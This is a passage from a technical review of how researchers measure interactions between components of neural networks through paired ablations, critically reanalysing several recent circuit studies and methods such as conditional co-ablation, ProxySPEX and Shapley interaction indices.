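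Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The overlap was higher, at 0.79, when they used new datasets instead of resampled ones. New data should bring at least as much sampling noise, so 0.561 may overstate the instability.

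Choices in the analysis can matter more than the sample of prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median overlap between circuits was 4%.

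Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections can overlap one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, but even at this lower rate, two researchers with defensible settings would often place the same behaviour in different parts of the model.

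Fixing the random seed that selected the prompts lowered the overall disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation measure lowered it by 13.8. Using more prompts would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement between the analyses. A confidence interval for I covers only the variation between prompts for one pair of sites, one kind of ablation and one output measure. To find out how much those choices matter, a researcher has to repeat the experiment with other reasonable ones.

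## Recent two-site studies and what their numbers support

Several studies from 2026 report enough numbers for readers to test the interpretation of an interaction. A good first step is to compare the joint effect with each single effect and with their sum.

### Joint effects smaller than a single effect

The classifier in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* has four layers with four attention heads each and separates particle jets produced by top quarks from ordinary ones. The model multiplies each head's output by a learned number, and the researchers ablated a head by setting that number to zero. They measured the effect as the drop in the mean logit difference, first for single heads on 5,000 top-quark jets and then for pairs of the six leading heads.

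The published sums determine each head's single effect. For the four pairs within a layer, they give the following values.

| Heads | Single effects | Joint effect | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.512 and 0.732 | 0.732 | −1.512 |
| 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.498 and 0.738 | 0.738 | −1.498 |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.498 and 0.638 | 0.638 | −1.498 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.738 and 0.638 | 0.638 | −0.738 |

The joint effect always equals the smaller single effect, so the interaction I is the negative of the larger single effect. Two pairs have an interaction of exactly −1.498 because the larger single effect is 1.498 in both.

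The researchers attribute these results to redundancy, because heads in the same layer write similar outputs. But as explained earlier, neither overlap nor compensation can make the joint effect smaller than the larger single effect. The similarity scores add little support, because they mainly separate the same two groups, same-layer pairs and cross-layer pairs. Every same-layer pair scores at least 0.81, and every cross-layer pair scores at most 0.48.

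The order of the heads supports the earlier suspicion of a programming error. The paper ranks the six heads by effect as 0.1, 1.3, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.3. In all four pairs, the joint run has the same effect as masking the lower-ranked head alone. A program that took the heads in this order and stored only one masked head per layer would overwrite the first with the second and produce exactly these values. Rerunning four conditions would show whether this happened. Any error may be limited to the pair runs, because performance in a separate test of the whole circuit rose with every head the researchers restored.

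A joint effect this small can also be real. *Structure is not mechanism* reports a similar case from ablating rows of weights in one MLP of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model.

| Rows ablated | Sum of single effects on the loss | Joint effect | I, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | +986.1% | +866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | +701.1% | +772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | +289.4% | +2.1% | −287.3 |

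Ablating row 161 alone raises the loss by 287.2%, but also ablating row 749, which is nearly harmless to ablate alone, removes almost all of that increase. Because a mistake in restoring the weights could produce such a result, the researchers repeated the measurements with independently written code. It reproduced every value, and the order of ablation made no difference. The first pair's joint effect exceeds both single effects (698.9% and 287.2%), which also shows that the code could ablate two rows in one layer. The jet study reports no comparable check.

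The eleven pairs of jet heads from different layers look more ordinary. Head 0.1 has interactions of −0.31 to −0.44 with the four later heads. For example, ablating head 0.1 reduces the effect of head 3.3 from 0.545 to 0.213. This fits a partly shared path, an explanation that path patching also supports. The researchers restored an earlier head's clean output in a corrupted run and measured how much each later head's output changed. Across the eleven pairs, the size of this change and the strength of the subadditivity have a rank correlation of 0.84.

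Most of that agreement comes from head 0.1, and without its four pairs the correlation is only 0.46. Head 0.1 also has the largest single effect, so ablating it may produce larger interactions simply because it disturbs the network more. Five of the other interactions are below 0.05 in size, and the table gives no confidence intervals, so even their signs are uncertain.

### Interactions in unsigned measures

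In *Gotta Catch them all*, researchers prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to play people who agree too readily, in about 950 situations involving social pressure. For a persona motivated by warmth and harmony, they ablated pairs of attention heads and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | Synergistic |
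| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | Synergistic |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | Strongly redundant |

A separate table lists single effects of 0.005 for head 22.10 and 0.011 for head 22.11. These add up to 0.016, not the 0.019 given for the pair experiment, which may have used different prompts. The joint effect is smaller than either head's own effect under both sets of figures. The same is true of the other two pairs labelled redundant, if we work out their single effects from the sums. Overlap alone therefore cannot explain the results for any of the three pairs.

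The joint effects could be this small even if the ablations' effects on the logits add exactly, because the interaction in KL is then their covariance, as shown earlier. For two small single effects KA and KB, this gives

joint KL ≈ KA + KB + 2r√(KA × KB)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of logit changes. The results would contradict additivity only if they required an r outside the range from −1 to 1.

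None of the six pairs does. The three synergistic pairs need correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, and the three redundant pairs need −0.7 to −0.9. The signs are also consistent with each other. Ablating heads 22.9, 22.3 and 26.6 would push the predictions in similar directions, while ablating head 18.5 would push against the effects of 22.9 and 22.3. The KL values are therefore consistent with additive logit effects, though they don't prove that the effects add. Comparing the changes token by token would test additivity directly.

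*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose eight triplets made up of one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, and ablated every combination within each triplet on 200 cells. They measured how much features at layer 17 changed, in standard deviations.

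Among 5,000 combinations of a triplet and a later feature, 4,703 (94.1%) were subadditive, 290 were additive and seven were superadditive. The paper concludes that the model's circuits are fundamentally subadditive. But it classifies each combination by dividing the absolute joint effect by the sum of the absolute single effects, so additive effects with opposite signs look subadditive.

This kind of cancellation could explain the average ratios. If the single effects were normally distributed around zero, independent and exactly additive, the average ratio would be about 0.72 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. The reported ratios are about 0.74 and 0.59. Adding a third effect gives more opportunity for cancellation, so the lower ratio for triplets is weak evidence that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

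However, cancellation alone should make only about 75% of cases subadditive, not 94.1%, because three effects with random signs all point the same way a quarter of the time. Real overlap may explain some of the difference. A floor may explain some too, because an ablation cannot reduce a later feature that another ablation has already switched off. Selection may also contribute, because the study counted only cases with at least one significant effect, and noise that exaggerates a single effect enough to make it significant also lowers the ratio.

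One triplet offers a partial control because it combines features from two biological processes, DNA repair and cell division. If subadditivity came from shared information about one process, this triplet should be closer to additive. Its ratio is 0.556, slightly below the average of 0.594 for triplets from a single process. This result doesn't support that explanation, but one triplet is too few to rule it out. Reanalysing the changes with their signs would distinguish cancellation from overlap without new ablations.

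The rarity of superadditive cases is more informative, because additive effects cannot produce them on this measure. Strong backup relationships seem rare among these triplets, at least for the later features the study counted.

### Two rows that do little alone

The two DNABERT-2 rows described earlier (264 and 294 in layer 9) show the opposite pattern. Ablating either one alone has little effect, but ablating both increases the loss by 2.04. *Structure is not mechanism* measured this on 256 stretches of the human genome, each 600 letters long. The model had to fill in the same 4,453 hidden tokens in every condition, so the design was paired.

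Neither row can be a backup that responds to the loss of the other, because both belong to the output matrix of the same MLP and receive the same hidden activity. Ablating one therefore leaves the other's output in that layer unchanged. The interaction must arise later, where the network processes their combined signal. Normalisation is a plausible cause because the researchers chose these rows for their unusually large outputs, but the experiment does not test it.

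The researchers also halved the weights in both rows instead of removing them. If the curvature were constant, a quarter of the 2.0118 interaction would remain, or 0.503, but they measured only 0.0528. This fits the threshold pattern described earlier. Testing more intermediate strengths would show whether the failure is abrupt.

The researchers also tested whether interactions help predict combinations they had not used to fit their models. They chose ten rows with large outputs, including these two, and measured 118 combinations of two or more ablations at each strength. They used 78 combinations to fit the predictions, 20 to tune them and 20 to test them. The table shows how much of the variation in the test results each method explained. A negative value means the method did worse than predicting the average every time.

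| Prediction | Half strength | Full ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted effect per row, added together | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| The same, plus a term for each of the 45 pairs | 0.888 | 0.790 |

Adding up the measured single effects did much worse, scoring −0.023 at half strength. Compared with the fitted additive model, the pair terms reduced average error by 54.7% at half strength and 24.4% under full ablation. They also improved predictions in all 100 alternative splits of the data, but these splits reused the same 118 combinations, so they are not independent replications.

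The pair term for rows 264 and 294 was the largest of the 45 at both strengths. This is good evidence that their interaction is not an artifact of one joint run, because the run that ablated only these two rows was not among the 118 combinations. Under full ablation, the pair terms left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, possibly because three or more rows interact. All the measurements come from one model and one set of sequences, so they provide little evidence of how common such pairs are.

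### An exploratory result in medical models

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* studies ten language models, six of which had further medical training. In each model, the researchers searched for MLP neurons that support right answers on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. To find them, they removed the fine differences among a neuron's output weights while keeping its overall scale. They then replaced the chosen neurons' activity with its average. In AlphaMed-8B, this lowered MedQA accuracy from 71.3% to 42.9%, the largest fall in the study, but hardly changed accuracy on two other medical tests.

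The study describes its joint ablation of attention heads and MLP neurons as an exploratory check. The clearest result is an interaction of −1.806 in AlphaMed-8B, where the joint effect is 5.822, or 76% of the sum of the two separate effects.

This result fits partial overlap if each group lowers the margin by more than 1.806 when ablated alone. Otherwise, the joint effect would be no larger than the larger single effect.

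The output measure suits this test well. For each question, the researchers compared the right answer's logit with that of the wrong answer that ranked highest in the intact model, and they used the same wrong answer in every run. If they had picked the top wrong answer again after each ablation, a switch to a different one could have created an interaction.

A floor effect is also unlikely to explain the shortfall. In another experiment, disrupting the 32 strongest neurons in AlphaMed-8B lowered the margin by 3.198, or 11.6% of its average. The average margin was therefore about 27.6 logits, and a joint effect of 5.822, if measured on the same scale, would leave most of it intact.

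The main weakness is that this is the most striking result of an exploratory comparison, and such results tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment. A replication should test the same heads and neurons on new questions.

### Predicting the sign in advance

*Copying Before Suppression* measures how Pythia models perform on the IOI task as they train. Early in training, the models tend to choose the repeated name, which is wrong. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chooses the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. At this stage and again at the end of training, the researchers replaced the activity at the second mention of the repeated name with random activity of the same length.

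| Stage of training | Logit difference, intact | Second mention replaced | Effect of the replacement, as a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.167 | −0.920 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.336 | +4.126 |

These four outputs have the same structure as a double ablation, with training stage in place of one ablation. Information at the second mention harms the early model and helps the finished one. The effect of the replacement changes by 5.046 between the two stages and reverses sign, so no order-preserving rescaling of the four averages can remove the interaction.

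To explain the results in the table, the researchers propose that certain heads in the model's early layers copy the name they read at its first mention. If so, giving these heads a different name at that position should make them support that name, and the right answer's margin over its strongest competitor should rise. The researchers tested this by changing only the information that the heads copy from the first mention. The margin rose in all four models, by 0.212 to 0.972, and every 95% interval excluded zero.

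The researchers got weaker evidence from a less specific test, in which they replaced the same heads' outputs with averages from other prompts. The margin again rose in all four models, but the interval excluded zero in only two. The name swap is also more informative because a head that favours the repeated name for some other reason would not necessarily follow the substituted name.

A predicted sign is especially useful when the sites harm performance. In the early Pythia-160M, replacing the first mention of the repeated name raises the logit difference by 2.152, and replacing the second raises it by 0.920. Expressed as drops, the effects are −2.152 and −0.920. The table shows the joint effect expected under different accounts if both mentions were replaced. The joint effect in the last row is invented.

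| Account | Joint effect, as a drop | I |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful signal needs both mentions | −2.152 | +0.920 |
| Each mention contributes separately | −3.072 | 0 |
| Either mention can partly replace the other | −4.000 | −0.928 |

As with the negative name movers, the usual reading of the sign fails here because the sites are harmful. A researcher who saw only a positive result could easily conclude that the mentions back each other up. Writing down the expected sign under each account before the joint run makes that mistake less likely and ensures that the result can contradict any of the accounts.

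### What each study establishes

| Experiment | What the numbers support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Jet heads in the same layer | No conclusion about the wiring yet | Whether the joint runs masked both heads |
| Jet heads in different layers | Head 0.1 probably works partly through later heads | The signs of the smallest interactions |
| SmolLM2 rows 161 and 749 | Ablating one row offsets the damage from ablating the other | Which later computation causes this |
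| Sycophancy heads | Some pairs of ablations appear to reinforce each other, others to oppose each other | Whether their effects on the logits interact at all |
| Single-cell features | Strong backup is rare among the tested triplets | How much subadditivity comes from overlap and how much from cancellation |
| DNABERT-2 rows 264 and 294 | A strong superadditive interaction that also helps to predict other combinations | Where it arises, and how common such pairs are |
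| AlphaMed-8B heads and neurons | A joint effect 24% below the sum in one exploratory test | Whether it recurs on new questions |
| Repeated names in Pythia | Information at the second mention changes from harmful to helpful during training | How the two mentions interact |

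## From one pair to groups of components

In the DNABERT-2 experiment, a model with a term for every pair of rows still left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, possibly because the interaction between two components can depend on whether a third is intact. A double ablation leaves every other component intact, so it measures the interaction in only one of the many possible states of the rest of the network.

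### Single, pairwise and higher terms

Let D(M) be the drop in the output when a researcher ablates every component in the set M. The interaction of A and B is then D(AB) − D(A) − D(B), as before. For three components, the three-way term is whatever the smaller terms fail to explain:

I_ABC = D(ABC) − D(A) − D(B) − D(C) − I_AB − I_AC − I_BC

Extending this to larger sets gives the Möbius decomposition, in which the joint effect of any set of components is exactly the sum of one term for each of its non-empty subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching with any number of components. The three-way term also equals the interaction of A and B when C is ablated minus their interaction when C is intact.

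Suppose three heads, A, B and C, can each supply the right name, and the output is 1 if at least one of them works. Ablating any one or two heads leaves the output at 1, so every single-head effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three lowers the output to 0. A researcher who tested every pair would conclude that the heads are additive and irrelevant. But with C ablated, A and B form an ordinary OR circuit with an interaction of +1. The table compares this case with two others.

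| Term | Any one of three is enough | All three are necessary | Any two of three are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each pairwise interaction | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Three-way term | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Joint effect of all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three-way term is +1 both for three interchangeable heads and for three components on a shared path, so its sign alone is weak evidence of how they are connected. A long list of high-order interactions may also come from a structure as simple as a shared path. A shared path of ten components has 1,023 nonzero terms, which alternate between +1 and −1, whereas ten interchangeable components have only one.

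Higher-order terms also affect the usual test of a circuit, in which researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. For the IOI circuit, this means ablating 118 heads together, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the result includes interactions among all groups of those heads.

### The cost of higher orders

An interaction term of order k combines the outputs of 2^k conditions, including the intact run. If the errors in these outputs are independent and equally large, the term's standard error grows by a factor of √2 with each additional order.

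| Order | Terms among 144 heads | Outputs in each term | Standard error relative to a single effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,296 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 16 | 2.8 |

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43, so nobody can measure the full decomposition. Measuring only pairs is more manageable. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all the heads one at a time on 48 prompts takes 2.9 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, all pairs would take about three and a half minutes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and ablating them one at a time takes 180 seconds, so its pairs would take about 26 hours and its triples about a year.

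In a small model, then, noise is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Each step up in order doubles the number of conditions, and the number of trials per condition must also double to keep the standard error constant. In the earlier example with behaviour rates and 100 trials per condition, a pairwise interaction had a standard error of about 0.10. For a ten-way interaction it would be about 1.5, although the rate can only range from 0 to 1. Pairing the conditions removes only the noise they share.

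### Removing a known group and scanning again

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, avoids measuring the terms separately. It starts from a group S that the researcher already knows, such as the three name movers. The researcher ablates every other head u once in the intact model and once with S removed, then calculates

score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S intact

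The size is the probability-weighted variance of logit changes (introduced earlier with KL divergence), averaged over prompts. For 141 candidate heads, the method takes 283 ablation conditions, compared with 567 if each candidate were paired with each name mover separately.

Gong and colleagues prove that the change in u's effect is the sum of all interactions between u and the group. The effect of u without S is D(S and u) − D(S). When both are written as sums of Möbius terms, every term without u cancels, leaving u's single effect plus all the terms that join u to one or more members of S. For the three name movers, the joint terms are three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. The scan measures only their total, so terms with opposite signs can cancel.

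A second proof shows why measurements on the intact model can miss a backup. Suppose the logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is a change that favours the right answer, q is 1 when S is intact and 0 when it is removed, and b is the backup's activity, normally 1. An irrelevant component n also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, b has no influence. The backup and n therefore have the same activity, the same gradient and the same single effect, all measured in the intact model. Any method that scores each component from these three quantities must give them the same score. Once q is 0, ablating b removes w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

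Gong and colleagues tested the method by trying to recover the eight documented backups from the 141 candidates. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best intact-state method (AtP*, a gradient-based estimate) | 0.665 |
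| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Pairwise interactions with each name mover, added together | 0.927 |
| AtP* after removal minus AtP* before | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since AtP* does nearly as well with the same subtraction. The higher-order terms add little in this circuit. The ranking also looks better by AUC than by its top entries, since only four of the first eight heads are documented backups.

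Comparing heads with one another can reveal these particular backups without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers across prompts identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that treat each component separately.

The choice of S matters a lot. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and size of the output change. Removing these groups gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the method is not just detecting a general response to damage. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, while leaving out two of the three name movers did not reduce it (AUC 0.94). A researcher who is unsure which heads belong in the group should therefore start with a small one.

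The evidence from other settings is weaker. In twelve tests with four kinds of head, the score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair that Gong and colleagues measured by freezing each head. In eight other models, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more chosen by each method. When conditional co-ablation chose the ten, the damage was on average 6.7 times as large as with random heads, compared with 6.9 times for AtP*, which uses only the intact model.

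This method also has two problems described earlier. A head that switches from harmful to helpful can get a lower score, and the scan can miss backups that compensate for one another. The researcher can add the first heads found to S and scan again, but S will then include any that were wrongly identified.

### Sorting connections with two searches

Chen and colleagues don't need to know the group in advance. They search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and label each connection AND, OR or ADDER according to which searches keep it, as described earlier. This takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary searches.

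The second search is necessary because noising alone finds only part of every OR. When a search removes connections one by one, removing the first input to an OR changes nothing, so the search discards that input. It keeps the last input because removing it would break the behaviour. The resulting circuit works on its own but omits the backups. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients can miss every input to an OR.

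This also explains why two correct circuits for the same behaviour can differ. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour includes every input to each AND and ADDER but only one input to each OR. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every input to each OR and ADDER but only one input to each AND.

The labels depend on the two searches being equally strict. If the noising search keeps more connections than the other, some ADDER inputs appear only in its circuit and are mislabeled as AND inputs. Chen and colleagues propose a misalignment score to detect this.

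Other circuits do not fit the three labels. Suppose a component needs any two of its three inputs. Corrupting one input leaves two, and restoring one input to a corrupted run supplies only one, so neither test of a single connection shows an effect. Ablating any pair gives an interaction of +1. The labels also do not show which inputs can replace each other. Four OR inputs to one component could be four interchangeable signals or two separate pairs of backups. Ablating two inputs at a time would distinguish these cases.

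### Fitting interactions to random ablations

Another approach is to ablate many random sets of components and fit a model to the outputs. Every run then provides information about many interactions. This can work with far fewer runs than there are interactions if only a few interactions matter.

SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this sparsity and can handle about 1,000 features, such as the words in a prompt. With 100 features, there are about 79 million possible groups of up to five, and SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find the interactions among them. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*, which also assumes that interactions among larger groups of features usually come with interactions among smaller groups of the same features. In two tasks, they found that when a group was among the strongest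 interactions, more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one feature from it were too.

ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the features and records the model's output for each. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trees can be converted exactly into a list of interaction coefficients, and the researcher keeps the largest, about 200 in the published examples. An optional last step refits these coefficients to the recorded outputs.

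In their larger tests, Butler and colleagues used 8n log₂ n masks for n features. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would need about 8,300 runs, somewhat fewer than testing every pair, though the fit also covers larger groups. For 1,024 heads, the method would need about 82,000 runs, compared with 524,000 to test every pair. They also applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions. Interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers, and the fitted model let them remove more heads than a model with only single effects did.

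The coefficients average over every possible state of the other components, so they do not describe the intact network. For a pair, the coefficient is −¼ times the average of I over those states. With 144 heads, about 95% of the states leave between 59 and 83 of the other 142 heads intact. A language model with half its heads missing may hardly perform the task, so a pair's average interaction can differ greatly from the interaction measured by a double ablation. Masking fewer components in each run would keep the network closer to normal, but it would change the quantity being estimated.

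Both assumptions can fail. A long shared path creates many interactions, so a short list of coefficients may describe it poorly. The trees are built one split at a time, and an exclusive-or of three components has no smaller interactions to guide those splits. Butler and colleagues check the fit on 1,000 new masks, which can reveal such failures. But these masks are applied to the same input, so a good fit does not show that the interactions recur on other prompts.

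### Shapley interaction indices

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the credit for a joint result by averaging each player's contribution over all groups of other players. The Shapley interaction index applies the same idea to pairs. Let T be the set of other components left intact, and let I_AB(T) be the interaction of A and B in that state. With n components in total,

index = −Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × I_AB(T)

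where the sum runs over every possible T. The minus sign appears because the index measures gains from restoring components. The weights give every size of T the same total weight. For 144 heads, the intact network therefore counts for 1/143 of the average.

For the three interchangeable heads, the interaction of A and B is 0 with C intact and +1 with C ablated. The index averages these to +0.5, so it shows a relationship that does not appear when only A and B are ablated. But neither state has an interaction of 0.5, and a pair with +1 in one state and −1 in the other would average zero. Computing the index exactly also requires measuring every subset, so researchers have to sample subsets or assume sparsity in a large model.

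A study can use a Shapley index without averaging over other components. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions between input tokens with a simplified Shapley-Taylor index that uses only the four outputs of a double ablation. The index is the length of the vector of interactions divided by the length of the intact output. In BERT, which fills in missing words, tokens from the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", interacted more strongly than average pairs. Because a length has no sign, the index cannot distinguish a shared path from a backup. They also converted logits to probabilities before computing the index, which carries the risks described earlier.

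### Synergy and redundancy as separate numbers

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues that no single number can describe a pair adequately, because it mixes synergy (components that work only together) with redundancy (components that can replace each other). The proof uses an exclusive-or of three inputs, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. Ablation replaces an input with a random bit, which makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. If all three inputs are ablated, restoring one or two doesn't change the average output. Some Shapley-type indices therefore give every pair a score of zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each a score of +¼ or −¼.

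The zeros depend on starting with the inputs ablated and then restoring them. If the intact output is 1, ablating either one or two inputs lowers the average output to 0.5, so an ordinary double ablation gives I = −0.5. For the three interchangeable heads, by contrast, pairwise interactions appear when heads are restored but not when they are ablated from the intact network. The proof shows that pairwise measurements can fail for particular circuits, but not that every pairwise measurement fails.

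The paper proposes two numbers for each pair, the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy across all states of the other components. Because the paper measures gains from restoration, synergy is the largest value of −I and redundancy is the largest value of +I. The researchers tested this on the ten IOI heads mentioned earlier, with mean ablation and five sets of 30 prompts. For each pair, the other eight heads have 256 possible states. The table averages the results over pairs with the same roles.

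| Roles | Pairs | Synergy (largest −I) | Redundancy (largest +I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first two rows fit the known circuit, in which induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads and do much the same job as duplicate token heads. But these interactions have the same sign in almost every state, so one signed number would have described them well. The name movers are the best case for reporting two numbers, though an average over three pairs cannot show whether any one pair takes both signs. The paper calls these pairs redundancy-dominated, which contradicts its own figures for the ten heads. In a larger test with 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher, at 0.236 against 0.203, but that test also counted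 head 10.10 as a name mover.

Taking the largest value over many states also exaggerates noise. If the errors were independent, the largest of 256 would average about 2.8 standard errors, so even an additive pair would appear to have both synergy and redundancy. The zero in the table suggests that noise was small for at least one pair. A test on artificial data with known answers is more worrying, because the estimated redundancy of pairs, which is what matters for finding backups, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the truth. The correlation for synergy was 0.91.

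### Screening many noisy pairs

Searching for interactions creates a multiple-comparison problem, because about 5% of additive pairs look significant by chance. Suppose 100 of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small really interact, and the experiment has 80% power to detect each one. Of the roughly 590 significant results, only about 80 would be real, and about 86% would be false.

The largest estimates are no more reliable. In the example with behaviour rates, each estimate of I had a standard error of 0.096. If all pairs were additive and their errors independent, the largest of the 10,296 estimates would still be about 0.39 in absolute value, roughly four times the real interaction of 0.10 in that example.

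The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%. For all pairs of heads, it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.57 standard errors. Detecting a given interaction with 80% power then takes about 3.7 times as many trials. For all triples, the threshold is 5.32, and each three-way term is also noisier. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. It suits a first screen whose results will be tested again.

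That second test should use new prompts, as with the choice of sites. Retesting only the 50 strongest pairs lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 4.57 to 3.29 standard errors. The screen can still miss real interactions, especially partial overlaps.

Known wiring can narrow the set of pairs to test before any screening. If the 36 S-inhibition pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested were all additive, about two of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. All 36 intervals excluded zero, in the direction the chain predicts. The weakest interaction might not remain significant after a correction for 36 tests, but the pattern across the group does not depend on that pair.
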